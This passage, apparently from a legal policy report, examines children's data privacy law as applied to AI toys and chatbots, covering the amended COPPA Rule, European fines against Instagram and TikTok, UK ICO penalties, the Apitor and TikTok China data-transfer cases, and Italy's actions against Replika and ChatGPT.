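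If the exception does not apply, the maker needs a parent's consent before the bear starts recording, but not a separate consent for the supplier to process the question. The Rule does not treat a supplier as a third party if it only supports the service's internal operations and uses the data for nothing else. The list of internal operations includes maintaining a service and personalising its content, but not writing answers, so a language model supplier may not qualify. In that case, sending it the recording is a disclosure, but the maker still needs no separate consent because the disclosure is integral to the service: the bear cannot answer without the supplier.

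The supplier's status still matters in other ways. If the supplier is a third party, the maker cannot use the audio exception or obtain consent by text message, and it must identify the supplier to parents. Whatever the supplier's status, the maker must take reasonable steps to check that the supplier can protect the data. It must also get written assurance that the supplier will do so. The FTC accepts a contract, an email or the supplier's standard terms as assurance.

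A supplier that also trains its own model on the child's question uses the data for another purpose, which makes it a third party under the Rule's own definition. The FTC therefore does not have to rely on its commentary alone. The maker must ask the parent for separate consent, tell the parent that the supplier will use the data for training, and let the child keep using the bear if the parent refuses. The FTC considers it a violation if a third party uses a child's data for a purpose the company has not disclosed.

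The Rule is much less strict if the maker trains its own speech software on the recordings. Nobody else receives the data in this first-party training, so the maker does not need separate consent for it. The maker must still tell parents how it will use the recordings and get their ordinary consent. It must also publish its purpose for the recordings and its timeframe for deleting them. If it decides to start training after parents have consented only to other uses, that is probably a material change that requires their consent again.

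The Rule and the commentary on product improvement can be read to allow a company to train its own models on children's data with one general consent, but the FTC did not say so outright. This reading is less certain if the company hires an outside firm to do the training. The company could argue that the firm merely helps run its service, but the AI statement covers disclosures for training without specifying whose model the data will improve.

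On this reading, the Rule favours companies that own their models. A large company that makes both the toy and the AI can include training in the consent that parents must give anyway. A small toymaker whose supplier wants to train on the same recordings must ask for separate consent, which many parents may refuse. In both cases, a company wants to use the child's words to train a commercial model. Sharing adds a real risk because another company then holds the recordings, but that risk does not explain why only the small toymaker's customers get a separate choice about training.

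### Does the ban on excessive collection close the gap?

The best argument against this reading comes from § 312.7, which bans requiring more data from a child than an activity reasonably needs. The FTC calls this an outright prohibition, which a parent's consent cannot lift. The bear's maker would probably violate it by requiring children to read test sentences aloud before playing, if the only reason was to gather training data.

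The argument is harder to make about a question the child asked anyway, because the maker needed those words to answer and the child disclosed nothing extra for training. Section 312.7 limits what a company may require children to disclose, but it does not directly limit what the company does with the data afterwards.

The FTC's remarks on advertising give parents a better argument. If a parent refuses to let a company use a child's data for behavioural advertising, the company may not make access depend on disclosing data for that purpose. It must also leave such advertising off by default. Training the maker's speech software is no more necessary to the bear's answer than advertising is, so parents should arguably have the same choice about training, although the FTC did not extend its remarks to it.

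Common Sense Media asked the FTC to advise companies to de-identify and aggregate most, if not all, of the children's data they use for machine learning. The FTC gave no such guidance, explaining that what is reasonably necessary depends on the facts. It also considered defining "activity" in § 312.7, which might have clarified whether a company must justify each feature separately, but decided that the question needed more thought.

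Under § 312.6, parents can also forbid further use of their child's data and have it deleted. The company may then end the child's service, unless § 312.7 prevents it. A parent who objects to training after buying the bear may have to accept it or own a bear that no longer talks. Deletion may also come too late to affect the model. The Rule defines deletion as removing personal information so that nobody can retrieve it in the normal course of business, so the duty probably doesn't cover a model that cannot reproduce the recording.

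### Voiceprints and security programmes

The Rule already treated a recording of a child's voice as personal information. The amendments add biometric identifiers that can be used to recognise someone automatically, such as voiceprints, faceprints and gait patterns. If the bear's maker turns a recording into a voiceprint to tell two sisters apart, the Rule still covers the voiceprint after the maker deletes the audio.

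The FTC first proposed to count all "data derived from voice data, gait data, or facial data" as biometric identifiers. Companies objected that the phrase was too broad, could hinder connected toys and speech software, and included data that could not identify anyone. The FTC agreed and removed the phrase. A measure of how excited a child sounds is therefore not a biometric identifier unless it can identify the child. It still counts as personal information if the company derives it from the child's speech and combines it with an account name or device number.

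The FTC rejected another industry request, to cover biometric data only when a company uses it to identify someone. It feared that companies would collect the data and keep it for later. It also refused a general exception for biometric data that companies delete promptly, because even brief storage exposes the data to theft, and children cannot replace a stolen voiceprint as they could a password.

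The new § 312.8 requires a written security programme. The company must put at least one employee in charge, assess the risks at least once a year, adopt and regularly test safeguards against them, and review the whole programme annually. The FTC based these requirements on a 2002 rule for financial institutions.

kidSAFE, which runs an FTC-approved industry scheme, called the requirements "extremely cost and resource prohibitive for small businesses" and wanted to exempt companies below a certain size. The FTC replied that kidSAFE had offered no evidence. It estimates that at least 94% of the roughly 6,140 operators under the Rule are small, so a broad exemption could have left most of them out. It did make compliance easier. The safeguards may depend on the company's size and the sensitivity of its data, the employee in charge may have other duties, and a general security programme is enough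 if it also protects children's data.

Another commenter wanted the FTC to consider requiring outside assessments and encryption of certain data, but the FTC declined to impose these on everyone. A toymaker that has never been the subject of an FTC case can therefore assess its own security, unlike VTech.

### Enforcement since April 2026

On the day of the compliance deadline, Bloomberg Government's *Companies Face New Enforcement Risks Under Kids’ Privacy Update* (2026) reported that companies expected the FTC to examine their privacy policies and their dealings with suppliers. TikTok's $400 million settlement four months later did not test the amendments, because the case concerned conduct under the earlier Rule. The government had filed it in 2024, according to CBS News' *TikTok to pay $400 million to settle claims* (2026).

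The retention policy requirement is probably the easiest of the new duties to enforce, because anyone can read a company's privacy notice and see whether it gives a timeframe. Amazon's current children's disclosure gives none, which is hard to reconcile with § 312.10 unless a timeframe appears elsewhere in Amazon's notice.

The FTC would find it much harder to detect a supplier that trains on children's conversations without separate consent. A toymaker that does not know about the training will not disclose it in its privacy notice. The Rule requires the toymaker to obtain the supplier's written assurance about the confidentiality, security and integrity of the data, but it does not require the supplier to promise not to train on the data. To prove a violation, the FTC would probably need the contract between the two companies and the supplier's training records.

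## Instagram and TikTok in Europe: default settings and large fines

The COPPA Rule, even as amended, covers only children under 13, so it would not have helped the teenagers in Ireland's cases against Instagram and TikTok. Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Instagram's owner, Meta, €405 million in 2022 and TikTok €345 million in 2023. It objected mainly to how the companies had designed their services and what they told children about them. It did not find in either case that the company should have asked for a parent's consent. Britain's regulator has relied more on parental consent, in cases about children under 13.

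### Phone numbers on children's profiles

In 2016, Instagram introduced business accounts for anyone aged 13 or over. These accounts showed users how many people saw their posts and how old their followers were. Until September 2019, a 14-year-old who wanted these statistics had to supply an email address or phone number, which Instagram then published on her profile. The sign-up screen filled in the contact details she had given when she registered. If her account was private, the screen also prompted her to make it public.

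According to the Data Protection Commission's *In the matter of Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* (2022), a researcher named David Stier told the company in February 2019 that contact details were visible in the source code of Instagram's web pages, which people without an account could read. He had checked more than 18,000 public accounts that appeared to belong to people in the EU, and estimated that over 4,000 exposed an email address and over 1,000 a phone number. He also listed 22 affected users who appeared to be under 18. The company removed the details from the code in March 2019, but email addresses appeared there again between August and November 2020.

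### Why Meta's lawful bases failed

Meta argued that it had to publish the details to perform its contract with children old enough to make one under national law. For younger children, it relied on legitimate interests. In a draft decision in December 2021, Ireland's regulator accepted that both grounds could apply. Regulators in six countries, including Germany, France and Italy, objected, and the Irish regulator referred the dispute to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

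The EDPB's *Binding Decision 2/2022* (2022) rejected both grounds. On the contract, the Board asked what an ordinary user would understand Instagram to be for, and whether publishing a child's phone number was integral to that purpose. Instagram's terms described connecting and sharing but did not explain business accounts, so a child could not reasonably have expected their number to be published. Customers could already send a business a direct message on Instagram, which was less intrusive. Meta also knew its users' ages, so it could have kept the contact button for shops and left it off children's profiles.

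A company's legitimate interest must be real and specific, and the company must need the data to pursue it, before that interest can be weighed against a child's interests. The Board found Meta's stated interest in "innovative products and features" vague, and doubted that Meta needed to publish children's contact details when direct messages were available. Even if Meta did need to publish them, the Board found that the children's interests came first, because dangerous adults could use the details to reach children and Meta had not warned the children of this risk. The Board gave Meta some credit for letting users decline to give contact details from September 2019, but found the change insufficient because the risk was still high and children still received no warning.

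The German regulators wanted to go further. They argued that only consent could justify publishing the details, and that Meta needed a parent's consent for children under 16. The Board set this objection aside because it was not tied closely enough to Ireland's draft and lacked detailed reasoning, so the Board never decided whether Meta should have asked parents.

The Board's ruling forced Ireland to add a finding that Meta had no lawful basis, but that finding accounts for only €20 million of the €405 million total. Of the rest, about €195 million was for failing to inform children properly, €100 million for poor design and excessive data, and €90 million for not assessing the risks in advance. The Board also said each fine should fall in the upper part of the range Ireland had proposed. Even so, the total was only about 30 hours of Meta's 2021 revenue.

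### Public unless the child changed it

Instagram also made every new personal account public by default, so anyone could see a child's posts, even without an Instagram account. The Irish regulator found that this broke Article 25's limits on default settings, because a public account was unnecessary for some children, who wanted to share only with followers they approved. Those children had to find the setting and change it themselves, and the regulator doubted that every 13-year-old would know how.

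Meta pointed to its safety guides, privacy controls and reporting tools. The Data Protection Commission replied that reporting an abusive message does not help a child who has already read it. At the time, adults could find children through their public posts and message them privately.

In March 2021, six months after the inquiry began, Instagram started asking new users to choose between a public and a private account. It later preselected the private option for children. Meta said the inquiry concerned old settings, according to The Irish Times' *Irish Data Protection Commissioner fines Instagram €405m* (2022). That is true, but the EDPB (2022) credited the inquiry with ending the practice. If so, the investigation protected children about 18 months before the fine.

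The final order gave Meta three months to fix the remaining problems, although Meta had asked for at least six. The company had to assess the risks of both practices and explain public accounts clearly. It also had to stop publishing children's contact details unless it could find a valid legal basis for doing so.

### TikTok's buttons and its family pairing

The TikTok inquiry covered the last five months of 2020, when TikTok also made teenagers' accounts public by default. TikTok gave them a choice but designed it badly. When a child registered, a pop-up offered a private account or, on the right, a "Skip" button that left the account public. Compliance Chief 360's *TikTok Hit with $368M Fine for Violating Data Privacy of Children* notes that skipping had further effects, such as opening the child's videos to comments. A second pop-up, shown when a child posted a video, steered them towards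 "Post Now".

Ireland's draft decision had not treated these designs as a separate breach. The Data Protection Commission (2023) reported that Berlin's regulator objected and that the Board required Ireland to find that TikTok had broken the GDPR's principle of fairness. This finding matters because, under the Instagram reasoning alone, a company could replace a public default with a screen on which nearly every child presses the wrong button.

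TikTok's "family pairing" feature let an adult link their account to a child's and control some of the child's settings, but TikTok did not check that the adult was the child's parent or guardian. The adult could switch on direct messages for a child over 16, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok fined €345m by Ireland's data regulator for violating children's privacy* (2023). A stranger who persuaded a teenager to pair accounts could therefore make that teenager easier to contact.

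As with Instagram, the largest part of TikTok's fine was for poor explanations. IAPP's *Key points of the DPC's GDPR decision on TikTok and children's data* puts that part at €180 million. TikTok had told children that "everyone" could see a public account, but had not made clear whether this included people who did not use TikTok.

### Did TikTok have to check ages better?

Ireland's draft decision found that TikTok's age checks complied with Article 25. Italy's regulator, which has since acted against chatbots without age checks, asked the Board to reverse that finding. The Board had serious doubts about how well the checks worked, but said it didn't have enough information about the technology available in 2020 to find a breach. The decision doesn't establish that asking users to type their birth date is good enough, so it would be a weak defence for a company that uses this method today.

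### Britain's cases about children under 13

In April 2023, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined TikTok £12.7 million. BDO's *TikTok Receives Significant GDPR Fine for Mishandling Children's Data* reports that the case covered about 1.4 million children under 13 between May 2018 and July 2020. The fine was therefore about £9 per child. TikTok accepts that some children under 13 got onto the platform by giving a false birth date. The ICO found that TikTok had used their data without a parent's consent and had not properly explained how it used data.

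TikTok first argued on appeal that it used the data for artistic purposes. To protect free expression, British law requires the ICO to get a court's permission before it fines anyone for using data for journalism, art, literature or academic work. Three Upper Tribunal judges rejected TikTok's argument in *TikTok -v- Information Commissioner* (2026). They held that the company's own purpose must be artistic, and that helping other people's creative work reach an audience is not enough. If TikTok had won, the ICO might have needed a court's permission to fine almost any platform where people post creative work.

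The ICO issued two more penalties in February 2026. It fined MediaLab, which owns the image-sharing site Imgur, £247,590 for failures between September 2021 and September 2025. Imgur's terms allowed children under 13 to use the site only with a parent's supervision, but the company did not check anyone's age, as the ICO's *Imgur owner MediaLab fined over children's privacy failures* (2026) explains. Imgur blocked British users within three weeks of the ICO's notice that it planned to fine MediaLab, according to Lewis Silkin's *The ICO steps up on protecting children online* (2026). The block stopped Imgur from collecting more British children's data, but it also shut out British adults.

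The ICO fined Reddit £14,472,500 because the company had no robust way of checking ages and did not assess the risks to children until January 2025 (*Reddit, Inc*, 2026). The ICO concluded that without proper age checks, Reddit had no lawful basis for using the data of children under 13. This goes much further than the Irish decision on TikTok because it treats weak age checks as making the data use itself unlawful. A chatbot company that bans young children in its terms but does little to keep them out would be exposed to the same argument. However, Reddit has appealed, so the reasoning may be overturned.

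### How long the cases took

| Case | Inquiry began | Decision | Appeal as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, Ireland | September 2020 | September 2022 | Meta challenged the decision; no final ruling appears to have followed |
| TikTok, Ireland | September 2021 | September 2023 | TikTok challenged the decision; no final ruling appears to have followed |
| TikTok, UK | 2019 | April 2023 | TikTok lost on the preliminary issue; the main appeal is still to be heard |
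| MediaLab, UK | March 2025 | February 2026 | No appeal appears to have been reported |
| Reddit, UK | March 2025 | February 2026 | Reddit appealed by 1 April; no ruling appears to have followed |

Each Irish case took about two years. In Instagram's case, regulators argued over the draft decision for almost nine months before it became final. The same stage took nearly a year in TikTok's case. The ICO has no partner regulators to consult, and its two latest cases took about 11 months each.

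Appeals can take much longer. More than three years after TikTok was fined, no tribunal had decided whether it broke the law, and a child who was 12 when the period under investigation ended is now an adult. The Upper Tribunal criticised the choice to hear TikTok's artistic-purposes argument separately because it delayed a ruling on whether TikTok broke the law.

### Which chatbot settings would pass?

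The questions in the two Irish decisions also apply to chatbots, though neither decision concerned one. Suppose a 14-year-old who uses a general chatbot for help with fractions tells it that classmates are bullying her. What would a child understand the service to be for? Does the default setting use more data than that requires, and is there a less intrusive way to do the same thing?

Saving her chat history is fairly easy to defend, because she would probably expect to find yesterday's conversation again. But that justifies keeping it only for her own use, and not for years after she stops using the service. The company could delete old conversations by default and let her save the ones she wants.

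Memory, which carries facts from one conversation into later ones, is harder to justify. The chatbot doesn't need a record of the bullying to explain fractions, and the company could leave memory off until she turns it on. Remembering everything by default would probably fail the test. Storing which topics she finds difficult is easier to justify for a maths tutor. The company might argue that a chatbot can respond more safely if it has a record of her distress. That is a serious argument, but it supports keeping a limited safety record rather than a general profile. The comparison with Instagram is imperfect, because a private memory does not let strangers contact her.

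A company doesn't need to train on a child's conversations to answer her, so the contract argument would probably fail, as it did for Meta. If the company relied on legitimate interests instead, it would have to explain why it couldn't train on conversations with adults, or with users who had agreed. It might reply that it needs children's conversations to serve children well, an argument Amazon could have made about children's speech. A clear explanation and an easy opt-out would help, but the Instagram ruling shows that an opt-out may not be enough. The company could also argue that "improving the model" is a purpose in itself, which arguably requires every conversation. The Irish regulator might well reject such a broad purpose, since it judged Instagram's default by what children wanted to share, but neither decision settles the point. Leaving training off for children is much safer.

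A setting that published her conversations, or let search engines find them, would almost certainly fail because it would closely resemble Instagram's public accounts. So would a sign-up screen where she agreed to publication by pressing a large "Continue" button and refused it through a faint link. A chatbot's parental controls could repeat TikTok's mistake if they let any adult link to her account. The harm could be worse if that adult could read what she had written about the bullying.

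These protections require the company to know users' ages. Software that estimates whether someone is under 18 is more useful here than under COPPA. A company that cannot tell which users are children could give everyone the protective settings and let adults change them.

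## Apitor and TikTok: data reachable from China

In May 2025, Ireland fined TikTok again, this time €530 million, because staff in China could read data about European users of every age. Four months later, the US government settled with Apitor, a Chinese maker of toy robots whose app had let a second Chinese company collect children's locations. The government alleged that Apitor had not asked parents for consent. Parental consent would have done little to help TikTok, because the GDPR has separate rules on sending data out of Europe.

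### How a toy robot's app collected locations

Apitor, based in Shenzhen, sells programmable robots for children aged 6 to 14 through online shops such as Amazon. Children steer the robots with a free app. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the Android version would not connect to a robot until the user gave the app permission to read the phone's location.

The request may have had an innocent explanation. Until Android 12 came out in 2021, Android generally required this permission for any app that searched for Bluetooth devices, because nearby Bluetooth transmitters can reveal a phone's location. But when a child grants the permission, it applies to the whole app, including any code from other companies.

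Apitor's app included JPush, an SDK that the Chinese company Jiguang offers for tasks such as sending notifications. Android treats an app and its SDKs as a single program, so once a child had turned on location for the robot, JPush's code could access it too. The app collected the child's precise location in the background and sent it to JPush's servers. An SDK can send data this way without the toymaker receiving a copy, so the toymaker has to examine what the app sends from the phone as well as what reaches its own servers.

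Jiguang's privacy policy let it use locations for advertising and share them with other companies. Apitor promised in its privacy policy to comply with COPPA but didn't mention that another company collected locations. To seek a civil penalty, the government had to show that Apitor knew the law, and it used that promise as evidence.

### Consent, not China

The complaint's only charge was that Apitor collected locations, or caused another company to collect them, without giving parents proper notice or getting their consent. The complaint did not state which country JPush's servers were in. The FTC mentioned China in the first sentence of its announcement, but *It's all about the kids*, a commentary by the law firm Reed Smith, points out that no charge depended on the recipient being Chinese.

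COPPA does not forbid sending children's data abroad. Apitor could have let Jiguang collect the same location data if parents had received proper notice and agreed. Under the amended COPPA Rule, Apitor would now need separate consent for Jiguang to use the data for advertising and would have to identify the recipient, but it would not have to tell parents which country the recipient is in. The charge would have been the same if the SDK had come from an American company.

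The court had entered the order by the end of September 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Stipulated Court Order Resolves Allegations that Chinese Toy Maker Apitor Technology Co* (2025). The proposed version, attached to the department's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2025), gave Apitor 60 days to delete its Android users' personal information unless it had obtained parents' consent. Apitor also had to provide a sworn count of the parents who had agreed, refused or not replied.

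However, Jiguang was not a defendant, and the order does not expressly require it to delete anything or require Apitor to request deletion. The location data that led to the case may therefore still be on Jiguang's servers.

### Collecting a penalty from Shenzhen

The government suspended Apitor's entire $500,000 penalty because the company could not pay. As with Edmodo, the full amount becomes due if the company misstated its finances. The FTC can demand documents within 14 days, question the company under oath and pose as a customer.

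These powers are harder to use against a company in Shenzhen. Its financial records are probably in China, where the Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored there to foreign law-enforcement agencies without official approval. Even if the penalty became due, the United States might have to ask a Chinese court to collect it, and courts generally refuse to enforce another government's fines.

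The government can threaten a company's access to American customers. Apitor agreed to let the case proceed without formal delivery of the court papers, and its president was to sign the settlement, probably because the company wanted to keep selling on Amazon and offering its app on Google Play. VTech, which is based in Hong Kong, paid its penalty in full, but it had a far larger American business to protect. A small seller can relist the same robot under a different brand name. The FTC said the $500,000 penalty and the rest of the order would deter other companies, but the penalty seems unlikely to do so because nobody has to pay it.

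### What Europe requires before data leaves

The GDPR lets data move freely within the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. To send data anywhere else, a company needs one of a few legal grounds. The simplest is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough. Japan, the UK and the United States have one, but China does not.

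Without such a decision, companies usually rely on standard contractual clauses, ready-made contract terms in which the recipient promises to protect the data. A contract cannot bind the recipient's government, so the EU's Court of Justice held in its 2020 *Schrems II* judgment that the sender must check whether the other country's laws let the recipient keep its promises. If they do not, the sender must add protections, such as encryption, that make the data's protection "essentially equivalent" to what people have in the EU, or stop sending the data.

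The GDPR also allows a transfer if someone explicitly consents after learning of the risks. European regulators reserve this exception for unusual cases, so a toymaker could not safely rely on it to transfer thousands of children's questions a day.

### Why remote access counted as a transfer

TikTok stored European users' data in Singapore and the United States, but ByteDance group staff in China could access some of it remotely. TikTok did not dispute this, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok challenge to DPC privacy breach finding opens before High Court* (2026). The Irish Data Protection Commission's decision was the first on transfers to China and the first about remote access rather than storage, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons noted in *Irish Data Protection Commission fines TikTok €530 million* (2025).

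When an engineer in Beijing opens a user's record, the data reaches a machine in China and a person whom the Chinese authorities can order to cooperate. Storing the original in Singapore does little to reduce the risk that the authorities will obtain it.

TikTok argued that China's laws on terrorism, counter-espionage, cybersecurity and national intelligence did not apply to data its staff read remotely. But according to the Irish Data Protection Commission (2025), TikTok's own assessment had described important differences between these laws and EU standards. The regulator found that TikTok had not properly assessed whether Chinese officials could read users' data, and so could not show that its contracts and other safeguards worked. This failure accounted for €485 million of the fine. The regulator did not announce any finding that officials had read the data.

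The other €45 million was for TikTok's privacy policy, which until December 2022 did not name China or explain that staff there could read data stored elsewhere.

Throughout the inquiry, TikTok told the regulator that it stored no European users' data in China. In April 2025, it admitted that some had been stored on Chinese servers, which it had discovered in February, and said it had since deleted that data. The regulator opened a second inquiry in July 2025 and does not appear to have announced a decision by early December 2026. TikTok had also made a false statement to the FTC about deleting children's data, so two regulators had relied on the company's account of what it stored and found it wrong.

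### The order to stop, and the appeals

Ireland's regulator gave TikTok six months from the end of the appeal period to comply or suspend its data transfers to China. According to Irish Legal News' *High Court*, TikTok's appeal automatically postponed the fine but not the other orders, so the company asked the court to pause those too.

On 13 November 2025, Judge Rory Mulcahy agreed to pause the order (*Tiktok Technology Limited & Anor v Data Protection Commission*, 2025). RTÉ reported that the court considered the risk to users limited and temporary, while the damage to TikTok from a suspension would be nearly impossible to quantify. The court was later told that the order would cost TikTok $3 billion, roughly five times the fine, according to The Irish Times. The Supreme Court left the pause in place in April 2026.

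On 3 June 2026, the High Court upheld the findings that TikTok had broken the law. The court rejected TikTok's argument that a company need only satisfy itself that the data will be safe, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026). A regulator may examine a company's assessment and reject it for a gap, without studying Chinese law itself. This makes transfer cases much easier to bring, since few regulators could prove what a foreign intelligence service does in practice.

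The court nevertheless cancelled the corrective orders and told the regulator to reconsider them. It found that the regulator had wrongly refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law and had failed to explain why Project Clover, TikTok's programme for protecting European data, did not justify a milder order. The programme includes pseudonymisation, which replaces identifying details with codes. TikTok could therefore continue the transfers while the regulator reconsidered, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*.

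Stanciuc also reported that the court had left the €530 million fine standing. According to a more precise account in the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*, the court upheld the regulator's right to impose fines but left the amount for a later judgment. In July, Newman (2026) reported in *TikTok to see more clarity on GDPR fine calculation from EU court* that the EU's highest court would give guidance relevant to the appeal.

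Even when a regulator can fine a company in Dublin, payment may be slow because Irish courts must confirm a data protection fine before the company has to pay it. By September 2026, companies had paid barely €20 million of the roughly €4.5 billion in fines the Irish regulator had imposed, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

### American limits that consent does not lift

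The United States now has two laws that restrict foreign access to personal data, and neither has a general exception for people who consent. Congress passed the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act in April 2024. It bars data brokers from providing Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. A company counts as controlled if, for example, people or companies based in one of those countries own at least 20% of it. Sensitive data includes precise location, private messages and any information about a person under 17, and the Act applies no matter how few people the data covers. But the Act excludes most toymakers, because a company is a data broker only if it sells or trades data that it did not collect directly from the people concerned.

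The Justice Department's bulk data rule, in force since April 2025, covers more kinds of business. It restricts American companies from giving certain data to China (including Hong Kong), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or to companies and people tied to them. The limits apply once the data covers more than a set number of Americans within 12 months:

- precise location: 1,000 devices;
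- biometric identifiers, such as voiceprints: 1,000 people;
- health or financial data: 10,000 people;
- linked identifiers, such as an account name with a device number: 100,000 people.

Human genetic data has even lower thresholds. The rule still applies if the data is encrypted or anonymised. It bans selling or licensing such data to these recipients, but American companies that meet federal security requirements may hire suppliers there. Deliberate violations can lead to prison.

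An American toymaker that used JPush as Apitor did could easily break this rule. In one example from the regulations, an American app passes bulk data through an SDK to a Chinese-owned company for targeted advertising, which counts as a banned sale. The rule does not bind Apitor, because it applies to "U.S. persons" and Apitor is a Chinese company that dealt with its users directly.

The FTC enforces the 2024 Act and sent warning letters to data brokers in February 2026. Neither law appears to have led to a penalty over children's data by early December.

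### A bear whose model runs in China

Suppose an American company sells the talking bear, and a supplier in China runs the language model that writes its answers. COPPA doesn't treat suppliers differently by country, so the company needs the same consents as it would for a supplier in California.

The bulk data rule may add a limit, depending on what the maker sends along with the child's question. What a child says to a toy does not automatically fall into one of the rule's listed categories. If the maker also sends her account name and device number, a popular bear could pass the rule's threshold of 100,000 users in a year. The maker would then have to keep the supplier from seeing the restricted data in readable form. It could remove the identifiers, since the model needs only the child's words to write an answer. What thousands of children say about their asthma would be much harder to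 remove, because it is part of those words.

A German maker using the same supplier would make a transfer with the first question, because the GDPR has no threshold. It would need the contract clauses and a thorough assessment of Chinese law. Moving the recordings to a server in Frankfurt would not solve the problem if the supplier's engineers in China could still open them to fix a fault. Pseudonymisation might help, but it works less well on conversations than on a list of videos watched, because a child may say her name and school while telling a story.

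Both systems are weaker when the toymaker is in China, has no local branch and runs its own model. The bulk data rule does not bind it. Under European Data Protection Board guidelines, data that a person gives directly to a foreign company does not count as a transfer, because no other company has exported it. COPPA and the rest of the GDPR still apply, but regulators would have the same trouble collecting a fine as the FTC had with Apitor. A local company with a Chinese supplier therefore faces stricter rules than a Chinese company that sells a similar bear to the same family online.

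Who can read children's conversations with an AI product matters more than where its model was developed. Some Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download. If an American company runs one of these models on servers in Ohio and nobody in China can access the conversations, the children's questions stay in the United States.

### Privacy or trade policy?

Location rules can serve trade and foreign policy more than privacy. The bulk data rule would let an American toymaker sell a child's location to an advertising company in Chicago, though she is no safer than if the company were in Shenzhen. The government chose the six countries based on their relations with the United States rather than their record on protecting children. In Europe, *Germany, Austria want TikTok under EU ownership* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two countries called in November 2026 for TikTok's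 EU business to go to European owners, citing access by the Chinese state. TikTok said the plan had no merit. Such a sale would also give European investors a valuable business.

Defenders of these rules can answer that families have less recourse when data is misused abroad. Parents can complain to the FTC about the Chicago company, and the agency can fine it and make it delete the data. Parents have no comparable remedy against a foreign intelligence service, and would probably never learn that it had their child's data.

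This answer is more convincing for the GDPR, which applies the same test to friendly countries. *Schrems II* struck down an arrangement for sending data to the United States, and in 2023 Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion for continuing to send data there. The American rules are easier to criticise as privacy law, but the government adopted them for national security, and they reduce one real danger. They don't stop an American company from buying a child's location, though a parent who reads the FTC's announcement about a "Chinese third party" could easily assume the law does.

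## Replika and ChatGPT in Italy: chatbots without age checks

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked two American chatbots in early 2023, Replika on 2 February and ChatGPT on 30 March. It objected that neither company checked users' ages or had shown a legal ground for training its model on personal data. Because neither company was established in the EU, the Garante could act without waiting for a lead authority such as Ireland's. It later fined both companies, but in March 2026 a court in Rome cancelled OpenAI's fine over ChatGPT without deciding whether the company had broken the law.

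### A companion app for adults that let children in

Replika, made by Luka of San Francisco, gives each user a virtual companion to treat as a friend, therapist, mentor or romantic partner. Luka said the service was only for adults. But Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, according to the regulator's final decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). If a user said she was a child, Replika kept talking to her, and its replies could include sexually explicit content.

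Luka answered that its mobile app already had an age gate, that Apple listed the app for ages 17 and over, and that adult content was behind a paywall. The Garante nevertheless found no age check, either at sign-up or during use. Luka's privacy policy could also have led users aged 13 to 17 to think they were allowed to use the service. In it, Luka asked children under 13 not to submit data, a request it had included because of COPPA, but did not say that the service excluded everyone under 18.

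The Garante relied on the principle of data minimisation. It reasoned that a service for adults does not need children's data, so by failing to keep children out, Luka collected more data than it needed. The Garante did not rely on parental consent because it found that the GDPR's rules on children's consent did not apply, as Luka did not offer Replika to children.

### What Luka fixed and what still failed

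In June 2023, the Garante agreed to suspend the block if Luka met six conditions, including an age gate, a clearer privacy policy and a plan to keep out under-18s. Luka said in July that it had met them all. It had also stopped offering sexual conversations to new users. It planned a paid version for Italy with romantic but not sexual content, and would treat the card payment as a further age check.

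The Garante's technical checks in April 2025 found gaps in the new system:

- A child who had signed up with a false birth date could later enter the real one and keep the account.
- After refusing a child, Replika was supposed to block new attempts for 24 hours. In a private browser window, the child could try again at once with another email address, even an invented one.
- The software that looked for children in conversations reacted only when users said unambiguously that they were under 18. It then merely asked them to confirm that they were over 18.

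Years earlier, Kurbo had also kept serving children after they corrected their birth dates. The Garante gave Luka 30 days to fix the system.

The Garante Privacy fined Luka €5 million, according to its press release *AI* (2025). The fine covered how Replika worked on 2 February 2023, not the later gaps. Luka had not answered the formal charges, but an appeal was pending by May 2025. It appears to have been still undecided in early December 2026.

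The decision left the legality of Replika's training largely open. Luka said it improved its model with users' reactions to replies, their ratings of conversations, and short extracts that gave those ratings context. It removed names and contact details from the extracts and shuffled them, and claimed a legitimate interest in using the data this way. The Garante found only that Luka had not identified a legal ground for this use by February 2023. It opened a separate inquiry into whether the training was lawful, asking what data Luka used and whether it made the data anonymous. Anonymity is the right thing to ask about for a companion app, because a child's account of a fight at home may identify her even without her name. The Garante does not appear to have announced a result.

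### Why Italy blocked ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying customers, 440 of them in Italy. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) explains that press reports of the bug prompted the investigation. The emergency order, issued ten days after the bug, went beyond it to cover OpenAI's lack of a legal ground for training, its failure to inform people, ChatGPT's false statements about real people, and the absence of any age check on a service with a minimum age of 13.

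The Garante's order restricted OpenAI's use of data about people in Italy. Because a chatbot cannot answer a question without processing it, OpenAI had to stop offering ChatGPT there. On 11 April, the Garante set nine conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain its training to users and non-users, let both object to it, and stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training. It also had to start asking all users their age immediately and produce a plan for a stronger age check by the end of May.

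OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions. It published a notice about training, offered online forms for objecting, and named legitimate interests as its legal ground. New users had to give a birth date. OpenAI blocked those under 13 and required those aged 13 to 17 to confirm that a parent had agreed. The check relied on teenagers to report both their age and their parent's agreement truthfully. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, OpenAI said it had worked with the regulator to restore ChatGPT a month after the order.

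### Training, transparency and age checks

The Garante adopted its final decision on ChatGPT in November 2024 and announced it that December. It fined OpenAI €15 million.

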